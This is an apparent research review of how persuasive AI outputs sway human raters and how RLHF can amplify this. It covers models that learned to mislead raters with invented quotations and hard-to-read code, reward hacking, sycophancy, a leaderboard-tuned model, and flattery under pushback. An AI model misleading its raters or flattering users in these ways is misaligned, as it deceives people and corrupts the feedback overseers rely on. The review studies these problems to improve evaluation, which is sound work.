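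Gallegos and colleagues corrected the factual errors in the messages before anyone read them, so their result doesn't show whether labels protect readers from false text. In Nahar and colleagues' experiment, labels mattered only for comments that contained a fallacy. The two results are consistent if people use the author label mainly to decide how hard to look for mistakes, since a label would then do little for a message without any. But Nahar and colleagues' AI label did not make readers stricter than no label, so neither experiment gives much reason to expect that an AI label would protect people from persuasive falsehoods.

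### Why persuasiveness ratings differ from belief change

People's ratings of how persuasive a text is can be a misleading measure of how much it changes beliefs. In the first conspiracy experiment, GPT-4o changed beliefs by about the same amount whether it argued for or against the conspiracy theory, but participants rated the strength of its arguments 4.11 out of 5 when it argued for the theory and 3.84 when it argued against it. They also said that the supportive version gave them more new information and was more collaborative, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to it. They considered both versions about equally unbiased.

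These ratings suggest that if developers used such conversations to choose between two models, they might favour the one that argues for conspiracy theories. If the ratings follow bell curves, a randomly chosen conversation in favour of a conspiracy theory would be rated higher for argument strength than a randomly chosen one against it about 59% of the time. Training on those ratings would give models a small but steady reward for telling people that their suspicions are correct.

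Costello and colleagues suggest that agreement explains some of the difference. Participants had chosen theories they found partly credible, so a model arguing against the theory had to challenge their judgement, while a model arguing for it could agree with them. People may have given the more agreeable conversation higher scores even if it didn't change their beliefs more.

Ratings can also diverge from belief change because readers start from different beliefs. Suppose one reader is already 90% sure of a claim and gives an essay supporting it top marks, but ends up only 91% sure. Another reader, who is 20% sure, rates the same essay lower because it is clumsy, but ends up 40% sure because of one fact in it. Gallegos and colleagues cite earlier work which found that ratings of the quality of political messages need not match how much the messages persuade. Similarly, readers rated the counter-stereotypes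 as fairly effective, but their own attitudes did not reliably change.

Model judges do not solve this problem. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) asked eight models whether replies on ChangeMyView, an online forum where people post an opinion and mark any reply that changes it, would have changed the poster's mind. The models scored between 0.08 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People were slightly more likely to change their minds when a reply used definite words such as "certainly" (an odds ratio of 1.07, where 1 means no link), but the models' judgements had no reliable link with such words. A developer who used these models to screen text for persuasiveness could therefore miss the small effect of a confident tone.

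### What readers' beliefs can reveal about raters

As in the older psychology experiments, none of these participants were asked to find faults in a model's outputs, so raters may be misled less often. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) argues that raters who mean to reward a model for being helpful may instead reward it for seeming helpful. The belief experiments make this plausible, but they don't measure how often it happens.

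The quiz comes closest to rating work, since people earned money for correct verdicts and knew that the advice could be wrong. If raters who can't check the answers responded the same way, a model arguing for a wrong answer might raise their false positive rate by about 15 percentage points. Raters who can search the web should usually do better, and raters who are paid by the task and don't care about accuracy could do worse.

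The models in most of these experiments also had instructions to persuade, while the mistakes that raters see are mostly accidental. A model that states a falsehood deliberately can choose evidence to support it. But an accidental mistake in an otherwise good answer may be harder to notice because the answer isn't written to persuade. Nobody argued the opposite side in these conversations either. An opponent would probably have helped people see what the model had left out.

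Raters often judge a single answer instead of holding a conversation, which should weaken the effect. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved political opinions by about 7 points, compared with about 10 for a conversation. However, most of the models in the belief experiments are now old. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two experiments with 19,145 people in which seven newer models persuaded better than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least, so any effect on raters may depend on which company's model they are rating.

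## What happens when models are trained on human ratings

Most of the models in the belief experiments were told to persuade, but RLHF could teach a model to produce convincing errors without anyone intending it.

### How a small weakness could grow

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, explain the danger by distinguishing whether an answer is correct, what a hurried rater would say about it, and what score a reward model would give it. Training directly raises only the reward model's score. Because the reward model learned from raters, a trick that earns a high score may also win raters' approval. Approval would then rise while correctness stayed the same, which would look like progress to the developer.

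Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training has this effect. RLHF usually balances a high score against staying close to the original model. If it does so perfectly, the trained model gives each answer with a probability proportional to

p × e^(βr)

where p is the answer's original probability, r is its score from the reward model, and β is the strength of the training. High-scoring answers become more common, and increasingly so as β grows.

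Suppose a model answers a question with a plain truth 70% of the time and a confident falsehood 30% of the time, and raters who see one of each choose the falsehood 55% of the time. A Bradley–Terry reward model will then score the falsehood higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2, and training will multiply the odds of the falsehood by (0.55/0.45)^β. The table shows how often the trained model would give the falsehood in this case, and how often it would if raters chose the falsehood 45% of the time instead.

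| Strength of training, β (invented example) | Raters choose the falsehood 55% of the time | Raters choose the falsehood 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 34% | 26% |
| 5 | 54% | 14% |
| 10 | 76% | 5% |

When raters slightly favour a falsehood, training makes it the model's usual answer. But raters who fall for it 45% of the time still make the model more truthful, because training reinforces the falsehood only if raters favour it on average. Shapira and colleagues show that the relevant average is of log-odds, so a few false answers that raters overwhelmingly reject can outweigh many that they mildly prefer. Strong training can break this pattern, because a few false answers with exceptionally high scores can come to dominate even if most false answers score badly.

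The problem is worse when a model can't find the right answer. Raters can then choose only between wrong answers, so even those who always recognise the truth may reward the more persuasive one.

A reward model can also amplify the raters' weaknesses. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as length, jargon or vagueness. On average, people slightly disliked the exaggerated features (a correlation of −0.12 with their choices), while a reward model favored them (+0.36). In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, raters had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. This small preference may have been enough for the reward models to treat jargon as a sign of quality. The same seems to happen with length, as *Reward Bias Substitution*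 (2026) cites a finding that RLHF greatly amplified a slight preference for longer answers.

If a model learns a habit that earns higher scores from the reward model but doesn't appeal to people, people can notice it and mark it down. A habit that also sways raters is more dangerous, and only an experiment with people can show whether training produces one.

### Raters before and after training

Wen and colleagues ran such an experiment with two tasks. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The answers treated as correct came from three to five people who had read the passage without a time limit. In the programming task, a model wrote a Python program. The program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's official tests, which averaged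 34 per problem.

The researchers used two small models, a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 for reading and a DeepSeek model of the same size for programming. They first trained the models to imitate human answers, then applied RLHF in three ways. For reading, they used one reward model trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and another trained on votes from Arena. For programming, they had too few ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest official tests. This imitated their raters, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. The correlation between this reward and raters' verdicts (0.59) was almost as high as the correlation between raters (0.63).

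Thirty-five raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the answers to reading questions. They had three minutes for each and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could write and run their own tests. Wen and colleagues had hired 65 people but dropped those who cheated, were careless or did badly during practice, including some who agreed blindly with the model. Raters earned more for correct verdicts. On 250 questions per task, they judged outputs from before and after RLHF. They didn't know which model had produced an output, and nobody saw the same question twice.

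| What the training rewarded | False positive rate, before and after | All verdicts wrong, before and after | Rise in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: predicted verdicts on arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 6.0 points |
| Reading: predicted Arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programming: passing two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | 14.3 points |

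Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely improved in any of them. The false positive rates cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the trained model's rate isn't higher merely because it failed on different questions. Each comparison seems to have included about 100 such questions, which by a rough calculation gives each rise a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. When the model had been trained on predicted verdicts, raters misjudged its reading answers more than half the time.

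The raters worked at least as hard when judging the trained model. Those judging answers about passages used their full three minutes for both versions of the model, and those judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's output and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of raters made more mistakes when judging the trained model, so the increase wasn't due to a few gullible people.

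The figures also suggest that sensitivity fell. Accepting more outputs raises approval, but it reduces errors if those outputs are right and adds to them if they are wrong. If correctness stayed constant, the changes in approval and errors imply that raters accepted wrong outputs roughly 17 to 22 points more often after training. Their acceptance of right outputs hardly changed in two of the comparisons and fell by about 10 points in the one where training rewarded predicted verdicts. Training mainly increased acceptance of wrong outputs, whereas GPT-4o's arguments about common sense had moved ratings of right and wrong answers about equally.

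The raters' comments help explain why. Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the original model's evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and RLHF made it more convincing. For example, the trained model defended a wrong answer about open-access publishing with a supposed quotation giving figures for the billions that open access would add to the British and American economies. The rater replied, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." The trained model also defended the same answer throughout, whereas the original sometimes switched from one answer to the other.

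Raters typically tried three to five tests, and the trained programming model wrote wrong programs that passed all of them. One program passed all four of a rater's tests and left the rater completely sure it was correct, but it passed only 26.8% of the official tests. The programs had also become harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic. In another case, a rater spotted the flaw in the original model's clearly structured program just by reading it. The trained model's program for the same problem passed fewer official tests, but the rater couldn't follow it, relied on three tests of his own and accepted it.

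As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models using true correctness as the reward. These models became more correct and the false positive rate rose much less, which suggests that the flawed rewards, not training in general, made the wrong outputs more convincing.

### The passages the models never saw

Wen and colleagues attribute their result to standard training. In 2026, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll disputed this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, after inspecting the code and rerunning part of the experiment.

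Chandna and colleagues found that neither reward model for the reading task was given the passage during RLHF. Each scored only the question, the two answers and the argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check whether it was. The model being trained received only the opening of the passage, because the code cut it off after about 480 tokens. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened passages for them and judged that about 86–88% of the shortened ones didn't contain enough information to determine the answer. When they repeated the original training with the reward model based on Arena votes, the model learned to choose the same letter (A or B) about 98% of the time.

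They then fixed this version of the experiment. They gave the full passage to both the reward model and the model in training, switched to Llama 3.1, which can process much longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had slipped from about 52% to 50%. (They report 36% and 70% in their appendix and don't explain the difference.) The scores the reward model gave also rose.

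To find out which change mattered, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model but withheld the text again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which shows how much the model needed the text, but it no longer fell during training as it had with Llama 2. They attribute the original reward hacking (a rising score with falling accuracy) entirely to the missing text. But the reward hacking disappeared in this test even though the text was missing, so the newer model or the instruction to reason first must have played some part. A model could also get better at convincing people while its accuracy stays flat, and they didn't repeat the study with human raters to check.

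They did not retrain the programming model either. The code for that experiment truncated about 30–35% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that raters found hard to follow. Most descriptions were complete, so truncation is less convincing as an explanation of the whole effect for programs than for reading.

The original researchers replied to Chandna and colleagues that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long source. Human judges in earlier experiments didn't have the whole text either. The researchers also argue that truncation is common in popular training software, and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts even if the largest ones can. They stand by their claim that the deception was unintended, though they accept that people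 may disagree about what counts as unintended.

The comparison with hurried raters is only partly convincing. The raters in this study could at least look for a quotation in the passage, but the reward model was given none of it, so inventing a quotation carried little risk during training. Readers of the paper could easily have missed this omission. An appendix lists the reward model's inputs without the passage, but the list looks like shorthand because it also leaves out the shortened passage that the model in training did receive.

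### What the experiment still shows

The re-examination weakens the claim that standard RLHF teaches models to mislead raters, but it doesn't directly affect the raters' verdicts. Raters judged real outputs from both versions of the model, and researchers who compared their verdicts with independent gold labels found that they accepted more wrong outputs after training. The reading experiment now supports a narrower conclusion, that a model can learn to mislead people when it mostly can't work out the answer and the reward model can't check it.

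Developers would normally try to avoid these conditions but may not always succeed. A question about an obscure court case, for example, could be too hard for the model, the reward model and the rater. Nobody has measured how much of ordinary training consists of such questions. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback, such as OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. But they doubt that this experiment shows much about training on paid raters' judgements.

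Raters' error rates were worrying even before RLHF made the model's errors more convincing. Although the raters were screened and earned more for correct verdicts, they accepted 41–47% of the wrong reading answers and 30% of the wrong programs. Time pressure probably explains much of this, since they had three minutes and a 5,000-token passage takes about a quarter of an hour to read. These rates don't show that presentation misled anyone.

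*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also compares a model before and after RLHF. The share of answers that received the top satisfaction rating rose by 48%, to more than 80%. On one of the paper's benchmarks, the model also produced more empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). Satisfaction ratings measure preference, so they don't show whether evaluators mistook false statements for true ones.

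### Agreeing with a user's mistakes

Some of the clearest evidence about what raters reward concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful answer. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, then used a regression to estimate how each feature affected the choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer crowdworkers chose. But no single feature changed the probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and crowdworkers also favoured truthful answers.

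The same researchers then tested 266 misconceptions. They instructed a model to agree convincingly with a user who held each misconception, generated 4,096 answers and used a reward model to select the best. The reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 preferred these answers to a short correction 95% of the time. The short corrections gave no explanation, so the reward model may have preferred the false answers for their detail. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually preferred it, but on the hardest misconceptions it still chose the false answer 45% of the time.

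Crowdworkers without internet access compared the false answers with the explained corrections. They too usually preferred the truth, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. These raters didn't necessarily share the user's misconception, so a wish to hear that they were right can't fully explain their mistakes. The false answers were the most appealing of thousands, and the experiment shows that raters sometimes prefer a well-written falsehood to a good correction. It doesn't show how much the writing contributed, because no rater saw the same falsehood in plainer words.

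As in the invented example, a reward model that prefers the truth most of the time can reduce sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues used best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Choosing from 4,096 answers written by the deliberately sycophantic model made the selected answers more truthful overall. But on the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the selected answers were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% when a perfect judge chose. Some kinds of sycophancy, including repeating a user's mistakes, increased during Claude 2's RLHF training. The model was already sycophantic before that training, so RLHF wasn't the only cause.

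Shapira and colleagues later looked for the same weakness in public reward models. They used factual questions on which the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. Best-of-N sampling made the model more sycophantic on these questions and less so on the others. This confirms that selection amplifies whatever tendencies a reward model's scores have. It is weaker evidence of where those tendencies came from, because the experiment started with finished reward models and collected no new human ratings.

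### Whether raters really prefer flattery

Agreement is only a problem when the user is wrong, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, separated valid from invalid claims in three sets of human choices: the crowdworker data that Sharma and colleagues had used, votes from Arena, and Community Alignment, a dataset with raters in five countries. A language model judged whether the user's claim was valid and how far each answer endorsed it. In a separate check, its judgements of whether an answer agreed inappropriately matched human labels about 92% of the time.

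The table shows how much more often the preferred answer was the more agreeable of the two than the less agreeable, in percentage points.

| User's claims | Crowdworkers | Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. This fits the crowdworker data and Community Alignment well, but it fits Arena less well, because voters there favoured agreement more strongly on invalid moral claims than on valid factual ones. Shapira and colleagues had conjectured that sycophancy would be worse when the person who asked the question also rates the answers, since people may share the misconceptions in their own questions. The Arena result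 is consistent with this conjecture, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

Training may strengthen a weak preference in the data. When the two answers differed in agreeableness, both the crowdworkers and the Arena voters chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time. In the invented example, a 55% preference was enough to make a falsehood the model's usual answer. The effect of training on these choices depends on what the reward model learns from them. The trained model will become more accurate if the reward model learns to reward agreement with valid claims, but if it learns to reward any agreement, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn it might, even mostly sensible choices could produce a sycophantic model.

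A chatbot's sycophancy doesn't prove that its raters preferred flattery, because models can also become sycophantic without human ratings. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an experiment in which training five models to imitate warmer conversations made them about 40% more likely to affirm users' false beliefs. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models, without further training.

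## Evidence from public leaderboards and deployed chatbots

Many people judge chatbots while using them for their own purposes, by voting on public websites or pressing a thumbs-up button, whereas paid raters judge answers to questions someone else chose. These users' judgements clearly show that people favour certain styles, but researchers have seldom checked whether the favoured answers were true.

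### How votes become a ranking

The best-known public leaderboard opened in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena, was later renamed LMArena and is now called Arena. Visitors write their own prompts and can vote for the better answer, a tie or "both are bad", according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026). They can continue the conversation before voting, and they learn the models' names only afterwards.

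Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* how the site turns these votes into a ranking. It uses the Bradley–Terry formula, as reward models do, but gives each model a single score for all of its answers. The site shows some pairs of models more often than others, so it gives more weight to votes on rarely shown pairs. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose lowest plausible score is above its highest plausible score, so several models can share first place.

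A single score is a simplification, and *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) cites evidence that Arena's votes don't fit it well. More importantly for this report, the score is calculated without checking whether an answer was true.

### How often votes survive a second look

Chiang and colleagues asked experts to judge 160 comparisons between GPT-4 Turbo and one of two weaker models. The experts were graduate students who didn't know which model had written which response. They spent three to five minutes on each comparison and checked facts with a search engine. They agreed with the original voters 73–83% of the time and with each other 79–90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

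These mistakes helped the weaker models. Voters preferred GPT-4 Turbo in 76% of its comparisons with one model and 81% with the other, while the experts preferred it in 83–89%. This gap doesn't show that style misled anyone, because careless voters choosing at random would also pull every result towards 50%.

Researchers reviewed 133 votes from *SciArena* (2025), a similar site for questions about scientific literature. They considered 74% clearly reasonable, 17% debatable and 9% wrong.

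Surge AI, a data-labelling company with a commercial interest in the matter, was much harsher, disagreeing with 52% of the 500 Arena votes it reviewed. That is about the rate expected if voters had chosen by coin toss, which is hard to reconcile with the other reviews, and Surge AI doesn't explain how it chose or judged the votes. Its examples are more convincing than its percentage. In one, the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, although the round pan has little more than half the area. Such votes clearly happen, but two examples are too few to show how often.

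Surge AI also says that voters skim for two seconds and then click, which is probably an exaggeration, at least for some audiences. *RSI Arena* (2026) describes a smaller site that ran for four days at a conference and online. The site counted a vote only if the voter had enough time to read both answers, and 77% of the votes passed this and its other checks.

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) checked the facts in 50 conversations between people and chatbots. Most were about things like recipes, travel or feelings, and the study identified only 12 responses that made factual claims. Nine of those contained an error, and in two cases the user had picked the option with the most mistakes. Most of the errors were plausible, such as slightly wrong numbers or invented books by real authors, but one user, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the model until they caught it making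 things up. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that many votes have little to do with truth because the question has no factual answer.

### Adjusting for length and formatting

In August 2024 Arena introduced style control, which estimates how much length and formatting contribute to winning and removes that contribution from the models' scores. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang reported in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* that the small models GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Length mattered much more than headings, bold text and lists.

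Tone also seems to affect how people vote. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025) used Google's Gemini to classify the tone of answers on Arena. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and neutral answers lost to those in every other tone except mildly negative. Adjusting for tone, emoji and formatting lowered Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on the leaderboard and raised Claude 3.7. According to Surge AI, Meta had tuned that version for the leaderboard. When someone asked it the time, it produced bullet points, bold text and emoji without answering.

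*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), the largest recent analysis, examined 137,293 votes on French conversations from Compar:IA, a leaderboard run by the French government. It excluded ties, measured length, formatting, readability and vocabulary, and accounted for which model had written each answer. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% better odds of winning, so it would win 52.6% of the time instead of 50% if the two were otherwise evenly matched. Extra length improved the odds by 8%, and a more varied vocabulary improved them by 17%.

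These advantages are small for a single vote but large enough to change the ranking. Adjusting for all the features moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. On the live leaderboard in July 2026, switching on the site's own style control moved OpenAI's GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

In a test by Zilinskas and colleagues, adjusting the ranking for style did not bring it closer to a measure of what models can do. They compared rankings of 38 models with an index by the research organisation Epoch AI that combines results from many capability tests. The index had a correlation of 0.72 with the raw ranking, 0.70 with a ranking adjusted for formatting, and 0.64 with one adjusted for everything. The first two figures don't differ reliably, and neither GPT-5.3 nor Mistral Medium was among the 38 models. Still, if voters' taste for style only misled them,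 the adjustments should have raised the correlation. The 0.72 correlation with the raw ranking also suggests that voters tend to prefer models that are better at difficult tasks.

Formatting mattered less in longer conversations. More bold text raised an answer's odds of winning by 16% when people voted after a single exchange, but by only 3% when they had continued the conversation. Perhaps people who engage more with the answers pay less attention to formatting. But users chose whether to continue, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

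Arena published both raw and style-controlled rankings in July 2026, while Compar:IA shows the adjusted ranking by default. Scale AI, which runs another leaderboard, also adjusts for how long answers take to load, according to its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*. None of these adjustments involves checking an answer's facts.

### Citations that don't support the claim

Some chatbots search the web and cite what they find, which should make their claims easier to check. In March 2025 Arena added a section for these chatbots. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 12,000 votes from the section's first seven weeks. Users favoured longer answers and those with more citations, although length mattered less than half as much when they were looking up a fact.

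To find out whether the relevance of the citations mattered, the researchers used a language model to split the answers in about 800 conversations into claims, and to label the web page cited for each claim as supporting it, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. Irrelevant citations were associated with almost as large an advantage as supporting ones, with coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29 in the Bradley–Terry model. Citations that contradicted the claim had no detectable effect.

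Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users may be influenced by the mere presence of citations. That seems likely, because some of the irrelevant citations were to pages on related subjects, and a user would have had to open and read them to see that they were irrelevant. But longer answers have room for more citations, both relevant and irrelevant, so part of the advantage of answers with more citations may come from their length or completeness.

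The researchers checked whether the cited pages supported the claims, not whether the claims were true. A model can attach a useless link to a correct statement or accurately cite a page that is wrong. The result therefore shows that users reward an unreliable sign of accuracy, but it doesn't show how many falsehoods they accepted because of it. Miroyan and colleagues don't treat the winning answer as the correct one. When three experts reviewed 100 votes, they agreed with the users 68% of the time, excluding ties.

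### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered and agreed with users too much. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial separately. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, so their feedback probably made the problem worse.

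Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and OpenAI had no specific test for it. The company released the update because of the positive signals from users and later said this was "the wrong call". It has since promised to block releases over problems of this kind even when A/B tests look good.

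This is some of the best evidence that approval from ordinary users can make a widely used model worse. It also shows that a few people's unease can be more informative than a favourable average. But OpenAI published no figures, described its explanation as an early assessment, and had changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up ratings.

The episode also shows that people like being agreed with, which is different from accepting falsehoods. OpenAI's examples of what went wrong include validating doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions. A reply telling someone that he was right to be angry with his sister may contain no false statement, and he may enjoy it without quite believing it. Conversely, someone can accept a confidently stated wrong date without any prior opinion about it.

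The two problems overlap when the user is already mistaken about a fact, but nobody has reported how many of the answers that got a thumbs-up agreed with the user's mistake.

Users who do suspect a mistake may also meet resistance from the model. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes a Harvard study of consultants who tried to expose errors in a model's output. The more the consultants pushed back, the more the model used persuasive techniques such as flattery.

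### Two studies from ChatGPT's first year

Two studies from 2023 came closer to checking whether the answers people approved were true, though the models they used are now obsolete. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) asked the free version of ChatGPT 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers. They compared its answers with the accepted human answers, documentation and other sources, and found errors in 52% of ChatGPT's answers.

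They then asked 12 programmers, mostly students, to compare ChatGPT's answers with human ones on up to eight questions. The answers had no labels and used the same formatting. The programmers could run code and search the web, except for Stack Overflow, but they had only 20 minutes and finished about five questions on average. They failed to recognise ChatGPT's wrong answers 39% of the time. Seven of them said its logical, comprehensive and readable explanations had made wrong answers believable.

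The programmers preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. Five of the eight ChatGPT answers in the exercise were wrong, so that figure would have been about 63% if the programmers had ignored correctness entirely. With only about 20 such choices, the difference between 63% and 77% could easily be chance rather than a preference for errors. The programmers also rated the human answers as more correct on average, at 4.4 out of 5 compared with 3.2, so they had some ability to tell good answers from bad. The study can't show how much ChatGPT's writing reduced that ability, because nobody saw the same errors in plainer prose.

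In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained small open models to imitate ChatGPT's answers. About 70 crowdworkers compared these models' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on standard tests of knowledge, factual questions and programming, the imitation models did no better than before the training, and sometimes did worse.

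In one example, a user asked how one machine-learning method improves on another. The imitation model structured its answer like ChatGPT's, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but the content was completely wrong. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that the models had learned ChatGPT's style but not its knowledge, and that crowdworkers with little expertise or time may miss the errors.

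This explanation is plausible, but the researchers tested the models' knowledge on different questions from the ones the crowdworkers saw. We therefore don't know how many of the approved answers were wrong. The models had also become much better at following instructions, so some of the approval was probably deserved.

### What observation cannot show

On a public leaderboard, people choose their own questions. Some ask because they don't know the answer, which makes them poor judges of it, while others, like the expert on Italian comics, ask to test the model. Chiang and colleagues expected Arena's users to be mainly hobbyists and researchers, who may test models more than most people do. Many users also don't vote. Search Arena had about half as many votes as conversations.

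Style and quality also tend to occur together. In the Compar:IA data, extra bold text seemed to improve the odds of winning by 29%, but this fell to 11% when Zilinskas and colleagues accounted for which model had written the answer. Much of the apparent effect therefore came from differences between models that use a lot of bold text and models that don't. Even the remaining 11% could partly reflect quality, if a model uses more bold text in its clearer, better-organised answers.

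Without gold labels, votes cannot show whether voters choose longer answers for their length or because they are right. Suppose that exactly one answer in each pair is right, and that the longer answer is right 60% of the time. Voters who always find the right answer will choose the longer one in 60% of pairs. Now suppose that a second group can't tell right from wrong but mildly prefers length, and also chooses the longer answer 60% of the time. This group picks the right answer in only 52% of pairs (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Style control would treat the two groups alike because they choose longer answers equally often, although only the second group's votes need correcting.

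Zilinskas and colleagues recommend an experiment that varies only how answers are presented. A leaderboard could run one on its users' own questions, for example by removing bold formatting from randomly chosen answers before showing them.

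## Designing the rating task so that style counts for less

A public leaderboard has to accept whatever questions and voters it gets, but the designer of a rating task can choose the question, the raters' working conditions, the texts they see and the analysis of their verdicts. Each of these choices can reduce the influence of style.

To test whether a measure protects raters from persuasive falsehoods, researchers would need to have raters judge the same falsehoods in plain and persuasive wording, with and without the measure. A measure that works would narrow the gap between how often raters accept the persuasive versions and how often they accept the plain ones. Nobody seems to have run this test on any of the measures below. Some are supported by studies of related problems, such as planted errors in ordinary prose or false news headlines, while the others are reasonable but lack even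 this indirect evidence.

### Asking about accuracy separately

Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* that a scale from 1 to 5 measures how an answer feels to the reader. They consider this suitable for rating readability but not truth, because a good overall impression raises people's scores for particular qualities (the halo effect). Nine of the 19 medical journal papers they sampled had used such scales to judge whether a model's output was correct or complete.

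The capital letters in ConSiDERS stand for six requirements. An evaluation should give consistent results, use scoring criteria that suit the task, and include questions that differentiate strong models from weak ones. It should also allow for the raters' experience and biases, check that models behave responsibly, and be cheap enough to scale up. Elangovan and colleagues provide a checklist for each requirement, but theirs is a position paper, and they didn't test whether raters are harder to sway in evaluations that follow these checklists.

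The easiest change is to ask for a separate judgement of accuracy. Wu and Aji tried this with their planted errors by having people compare the answers on accuracy, helpfulness and language, and calculated Elo ratings for each. Crowdworkers gave short correct answers an accuracy rating of 963 and short answers with several major errors 955. An eight-point lead corresponds to an expected score of 51%, barely above chance. The lead had been 33 points on overall quality. Crowdworkers also rated long answers with several minor errors as more accurate (1036) than short correct ones, so length still influenced their judgements of accuracy.

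The separate question didn't change much for the experts either, because they had already given accuracy a lot of weight. But it did help GPT-4, which Wu and Aji also used as a judge. On overall quality, GPT-4 had preferred long answers with several minor errors to short correct ones, by 1206 to 1096. On accuracy, it preferred the short correct answers, by 1158 to 993. A separate question seems to help a judge who notices an error but gives it too little weight. Raters usually don't notice the error in a persuasive falsehood, though, and a separate question can't help with that.

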